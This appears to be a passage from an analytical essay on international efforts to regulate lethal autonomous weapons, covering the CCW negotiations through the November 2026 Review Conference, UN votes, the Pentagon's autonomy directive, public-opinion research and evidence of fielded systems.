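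The talks went worse the following year. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The experts lost two of their five days and spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on the draft report. The experts could not agree whether to meet for 10 or 20 days in 2023. In *An Agenda for Action*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic concluded that the CCW had run its course and urged states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

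In 2023 CCW members asked the GGE to draft elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the working text after each round of talks. At the session in March 2026 the United States objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care". Other delegations considered this wording too weak.

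The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the report for not fully reflecting the progress made, but called it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile gone to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

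| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | That the Secretary-General collect states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

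Support stayed roughly level while the requests became more demanding. The United States, however, voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against them in 2025 and 2026. The other opponents in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the 163 votes put pressure on the CCW but could not make it negotiate.

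### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol to follow in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified.

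Russia's first objection was about procedure. In the week before the conference, it had blocked the agendas of two annual meetings on existing protocols. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". The target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Even the United States and Britain objected to these conditions.

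The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda, so delegates held informal talks instead. The United States then proposed five years of discussions on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's report *Killer robots*.

Two EU diplomats said in a Politico report that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument" but not specifically a binding protocol.

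*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome. He relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but his account agrees with news agency reports on the main points. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

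During Friday night the treaty's supporters retreated from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. They then dropped the presumption. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text on the screen still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 the prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

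Negotiators decided that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law. A group of governmental experts will begin work in 2027 and report back in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. If the experts draft a protocol, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons will still need consensus to adopt it.

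Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but the objections he reports from the last hours came from Russia. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, also attributes the weakened outcome to Russia, while listing the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. The consensus rule makes it hard to divide the blame more exactly, because once one state vetoes a proposal, others that dislike it don't have to.

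The new mandate is still a small advance. In 2021 states had agreed to work out only "possible measures", and in 2023 only the elements of an instrument. They have now agreed to develop the instrument itself, with a date for reporting back.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement". But she acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, since Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk because armed forces were already deploying the technology. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding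 rules within a year, regretted the decision and repeated its appeal for a treaty.

### How many states want a treaty

Published counts of supportive states in 2026 range from 98 to 163 because they measure different things.

The lowest figure, 98 states, comes from Stop Killer Robots' own count halfway through the Review Conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. Reuters wrote after the conference that "around 100 countries" had backed legally binding rules within a short time, which may refer to the same group.

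Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring project, keeps a running tally of states that have called for a legally binding instrument, which gives a figure of about 130. The tally includes states whether or not they belong to the CCW or pressed for an instrument in Geneva that week. The CCW has 128 members, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

The figure of 163 counts the states that voted for the committee resolution of 29 October 2026. This is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which even a state that prefers voluntary guidelines could vote for. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, yet none of them had voted against the resolution. The best estimate of support for a binding treaty on a short timetable is therefore about 100 states.

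### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main reason to stay in the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it. A treaty without them would mostly bind states that were not going to build the most advanced autonomous weapons. Brian Wood of Amnesty International raised this problem in London in 2013. It also helps explain why Brazil, Ireland, Austria and Belgium softened their positions in the final hours of the 2026 conference instead of letting it fail. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. Another diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility".

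Those who want to leave the talks answer that the major powers take part to prevent a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* points to three treaties that states negotiated elsewhere after consensus-based talks had frustrated them. Groups of willing governments produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and the General Assembly started the negotiations for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. In each case the negotiating states shared the aim of a ban, set deadlines, let NGOs take part and could make decisions by vote.

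States that want a ban can write one quickly among themselves. The landmine and cluster munitions negotiations each took less than a year and a half. About 100 supporters would be enough to do the same for autonomous weapons, since 107 states adopted the cluster munitions treaty. But such a ban does not bind the strongest armies. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Members may also leave when war seems close, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia.

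As long as a few powers lead in making autonomous weapons, a treaty without them would restrain little. But Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, expects the weapons to spread to many states, armed groups and criminals because some are easy to buy or build. If they do, a hundred states that banned production and sales on their own territory could make a real difference.

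States could also use both routes. Just before the 2026 conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Landmines already fall under two sets of rules. In 1996 CCW members tightened their mine protocol without banning antipersonnel mines, and a year later a separate treaty negotiated outside the CCW banned them completely. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, but the weaker protocol still binds them.

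## What the campaign changed and what it did not

### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive counted a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it could choose and attack targets with no further input from an operator. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials had to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

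Supervised guns that protect ships and bases from missiles did not need this approval as long as they did not select people as targets, and neither did systems that only jam or disrupt equipment. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the review for an urgent military need.

Two days is far too short a time for *Losing Humanity* to have prompted the Pentagon directive. A directive passes through many offices before the deputy secretary signs it, and a working group led by Paul Scharre, then a policy official in the department, had already drafted this one. Its members may have known the writing of Sharkey and other academics, but the timing is no evidence that they acted on it. Rosert and Sauer see influence in the other direction, and credit the Pentagon with the definition that the campaign and the Red Cross later used. That is doubtful, because *Losing Humanity* already contained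 nearly the same definition.

Critics of autonomous weapons disagreed about what the directive meant. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic described it as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, though with waivers and a ten-year limit. Mark Gubrud, who had called for a ban in 2004, thought it cleared the way for these weapons. His reading fits the text better, because the directive does not forbid any lethal weapon outright and sets out how officials can approve one.

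The Pentagon replaced its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and after nearly ten years of campaigning the Pentagon still had not accepted a duty of human control.

### The UN agenda and "meaningful human control"

The campaign has a much better claim to have brought autonomous weapons into UN arms control talks. Rosert and Sauer found that governments agreed almost unanimously that civil society was responsible for this, and states from the global South regularly acknowledge the campaign's influence in official statements. It did not act alone. Heyns's report to the Human Rights Council is dated 9 April 2013, two weeks before the London launch, so the subject would have reached the UN that spring anyway. But a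 report to a human rights body does not by itself lead to arms control talks, and the campaign spent the following months lobbying for them.

The campaign's influence is easiest to trace in the phrase "meaningful human control", because a member organisation, Article 36, introduced it in 2013. In a 2016 paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained what such control would need. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the weapon, the aim and the surroundings, and be able to make a timely judgement and intervene. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

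Delegations took up the phrase "meaningful human control" from the first expert meeting in 2014. By 2020, according to Rosert and Sauer, a group of governments wanted a treaty that would require such control, and a majority at least said they supported the idea. The guiding principles of 2019 left out the phrase and referred to human responsibility instead. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, wrote that a binding duty of human control was so hard to agree in the CCW because it needed new diplomatic language and because armed forces were reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy.

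The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it was vague. A government could say that humans must keep control without saying how much, over which decisions or for how long. The phrase was still specific enough to worry the United States, which in March 2026 objected even to the shorter term "human control".

### Members and scientists

The coalition had 48 member groups in 23 countries by late 2013. It had 172 in 65 countries by February 2021, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), and more than 300 in 2026. Its growth shows successful organising but is not a good measure of influence, since any NGO that supported the goal could join. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules throughout.

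In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that warned of a "military AI arms race". More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, as Sauer (2016) noted in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it. The institute was not a member of the campaign, and its letter mainly argued that autonomous weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would spread to terrorists and dictators, whereas *Losing Humanity* had concentrated on the laws of war.

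The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", wording that came at least partly from the campaign. ICRAC had collected 272 experts' signatures for a ban two years earlier. The letter brought the proposed ban far more scientific support than the campaign had gathered by itself, but there is no good evidence that the campaign caused the letter.

### What the polls measured

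The campaign often cites public opinion, partly because the Martens Clause refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Its best-known figure comes from an online Ipsos poll conducted in December 2018. Ipsos (2019) reported that 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the weapons, up from 56% in 2017, while 22% supported them and 17% were unsure. Ipsos questioned between 500 and 1,000 people in each country, and described the weapons as able to select and attack targets without human intervention.

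Opposition to killer robots was 74% in South Korea, 60% in China, 59% in Russia, 54% in Britain and 52% in the United States, according to Amnesty International USA. The South Korean, Russian and American governments had said a month earlier that they would not support treaty negotiations. A later Ipsos round gave nearly the same overall result. Among opponents in that round, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction.

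The campaign commissioned these polls, but an independent survey suggests that the opposition they found was real. Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. She published this result within two months of the London launch, when probably few Americans had heard of the campaign. Five years later, the Ipsos figure for the United States was three points lower. The two surveys asked different questions, so this does not prove that opposition fell, but it gives no sign that the campaign turned more Americans against the weapons.

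Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 directive, tested how firm this opposition was. In his 2016 experiment, 48% of Americans who received no extra information opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Opposition was weaker among participants he told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

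Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had given people only reasons to approve and had not asked them to imagine civilian deaths or a machine out of control. She also argued that conscience is a moral belief, which people may hold even when they would set it aside for a practical benefit. In her own survey, most supporters wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents more often gave moral reasons. Horowitz replied on Duck of Minerva (2016) that they agreed on a lot and that he had set out to measure how political arguments would change opinion.

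Carpenter is right that Horowitz's experiment could not show what people believe before anyone tries to persuade them. But a ban has to hold in wartime, when generals and ministers will make the same arguments that Horowitz tested.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the argument most important to the case for a permanent ban, that machines might make fewer mistakes. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one.

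Only 7% of the people who learned nothing about the risks preferred the autonomous drone. When the researchers said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When they said that the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, so roughly half the group or more preferred the autonomous drone. Giving the autonomous drone a much larger safety advantage made no significant further difference.

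Much of the original aversion apparently came from an assumption that autonomous drones are less accurate. A separate sample of 300 people guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55% of the time and the remote-controlled drone 37%. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not change their choice. Rosendorf and colleagues concluded that if autonomous weapons prove more reliable than human-operated ones, the public will support them. However, their scenario asked people to choose between two ways of killing and did not let them reject the strike.

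The newest large survey also shows how much the answers depend on the question. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive weapon attacking enemy forces and did not mention civilians, so one cannot compare the results directly with the Ipsos polls or conclude that opposition has faded.

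Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept this particular system, but their objection did not extend to military AI in general. Believing that AI benefits society predicted support much more strongly, even for the fully autonomous weapon.

### Did the name help?

Supporters of autonomous weapons have accused the campaign of using science fiction to frighten people. Carpenter tested this in her 2013 survey by describing the weapons to some people as "killer robots" and to others in neutral terms. The label made no difference to opposition to the weapons or to support for a campaign against them. Carpenter said at the time that NGOs were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

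For an article published in 2016, she interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. This method could show how they used science fiction, but not how the public responded to it. She and Kevin Young therefore ran a larger experiment, published in 2018, with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied the label again, and they also varied when they asked people which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got these questions before the ones about the weapons, and the other half got them afterwards.

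Young and Carpenter reported on the politics site Good Authority that neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been asked about the genre, but they were too few to explain the general opposition.

The experiments are fairly good evidence against the charge of scaremongering, at least for Americans. But they didn't measure the name's effects on media coverage and on diplomats, which probably mattered more to the campaign. Carpenter thought the name affected media coverage, and participants at the London conference had chosen it partly to get attention. It may have done some harm among diplomats. Rosert and Sauer argued that it made the weapons sound futuristic, which helped opponents dismiss the UN talks as premature speculation.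 They didn't measure this effect, and the talks continued anyway.

### Why the landmine method fitted badly

Rosert and Sauer's larger criticism was of the strategy behind the name. They compared the campaign with the efforts that led to the bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and antipersonnel mines in 1997.

| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that campaigners could show | Sudden, permanent loss of sight | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital data | No characteristic injury |
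| Main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering of soldiers | Failure to distinguish civilians from soldiers | At first the same as for mines |
| What a ban covers | Lasers designed to blind | A recognisable device | A function that many weapons can have |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France, later the United States | Canada | None by 2020 |

Autonomous weapons are harder to define than landmines, which are a distinct type of weapon whoever lays them. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and an operator may use it for some tasks and not others. A drone that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that a pilot controls. Campaigners therefore find it hard to stigmatize a particular object, and governments find it hard to agree which weapons a treaty would cover.

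The legal argument was also less secure than the one against landmines. Mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and better engineering would not change that for the millions already in the ground. Software can improve, however, and Rosert and Sauer feared that a campaign based on machines' inability to distinguish civilians would lose its main argument if machines became able to do so.

They recommended that the campaign base its case on human dignity, ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon, and press CCW members to start voting. The work of Rosendorf and colleagues casts doubt on the first recommendation. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a remote-controlled one, although 41% thought the autonomous drone less ethical. Dignity may be the more durable philosophical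 argument, but the fear of mistakes has more effect on the public.

The third recommendation has made no progress. Rosert and Sauer pointed out that consensus is a CCW tradition that the convention does not strictly require. But the states that benefit from the veto would have to accept losing it, and Russia has used it even to block agendas.

Campaigners answered the charge that they lacked a legal basis by citing precedent. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued in 2016 that a lack of control had been one of the reasons for earlier bans, including those on mines and on biological weapons, whose effects nobody can direct after release. On this view, the campaign was applying disarmament law's old concern with human control to a new technology. Rosert and Sauer accepted the precedent but considered it weaker than an established rule such as distinction.

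The coalition also followed the landmine campaign less closely than it suggested. Carpenter noted in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* (World Politics Review) that the campaigns on mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference. By January 2022 the killer robots campaign had stayed in the CCW through two, partly because of the pandemic. Campaigners still defend the general approach. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, advises them to keep the approach's basic principles but adapt their messages, partnerships and tactics.

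### From one ban to two sets of rules

The campaign had begun to adopt the second recommendation before Rosert and Sauer's article appeared. In November 2019 it published the main elements of the treaty it wanted. The treaty would place a general obligation on states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would prohibit weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, such as those that use sensors to target people, and set rules to keep people in control of all other weapons that select and engage targets.

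Article 36 did much of the preparatory work, publishing papers in 2019 on the structure of such rules, on weapons that target people, and on "target profiles", the patterns of sensor data that cause a weapon to fire. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended a similar combination, with a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits on the rest. Public descriptions of the campaign changed more slowly. In February 2021 Human Rights Watch still described the coalition as working to "ban fully autonomous weapons".

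The new demand also eased the problem that missile defences had posed at the London conference. Under the two-part approach, a naval gun could remain legal, with limits on where, when and at what it fires.

The change made the campaign's position easier for governments to support. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a ban in 2020, and about 100 pressed for binding rules in 2026. These are different demands, so the increase does not mean that 70 more states came to support a ban. The drawback is that the campaign's position now depends on what counts as enough control, a question the founders postponed.

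### Autonomous weapons in use

The campaign failed to get states to agree to a ban before anyone fielded the weapons. If Rosert and Sauer are right to count Israel's Harpy as fully autonomous, it was already too late in 2013. Human Rights Watch had classed the Harpy only as a precursor. Rosendorf and colleagues add that the people who launch a Harpy can't stop it once it has found a matching target. It attacks radars, but may also kill people near them.

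The evidence is much less clear for weapons that select people as targets. The UN report on Libya did not establish whether a person had approved the attacks there. Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of the war in Ukraine, but they rely on other people's reports, and "autonomous" can refer to navigation or surveillance as well as to choosing a target. On many Ukrainian attack drones, software steers the last stretch so that jamming the radio link does not save the target. An operator still picks that target, which is the decision the campaign wants to keep in human hands.

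The United States reportedly relied on AI to select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran, which allowed it to hit an unprecedented number quickly. Reports of civilian casualties followed. These strikes would also fall outside the 2012 definition if officers approved each target, but approval means little if they had only seconds to give it.

Armed forces have fielded weapons that choose and attack equipment by themselves, and they use AI to help choose human targets. Allegations that any of them has regularly let a machine make the final choice to kill a person remain unproven. They are hard to check because someone who sees a drone strike from the ground usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program selected the target.
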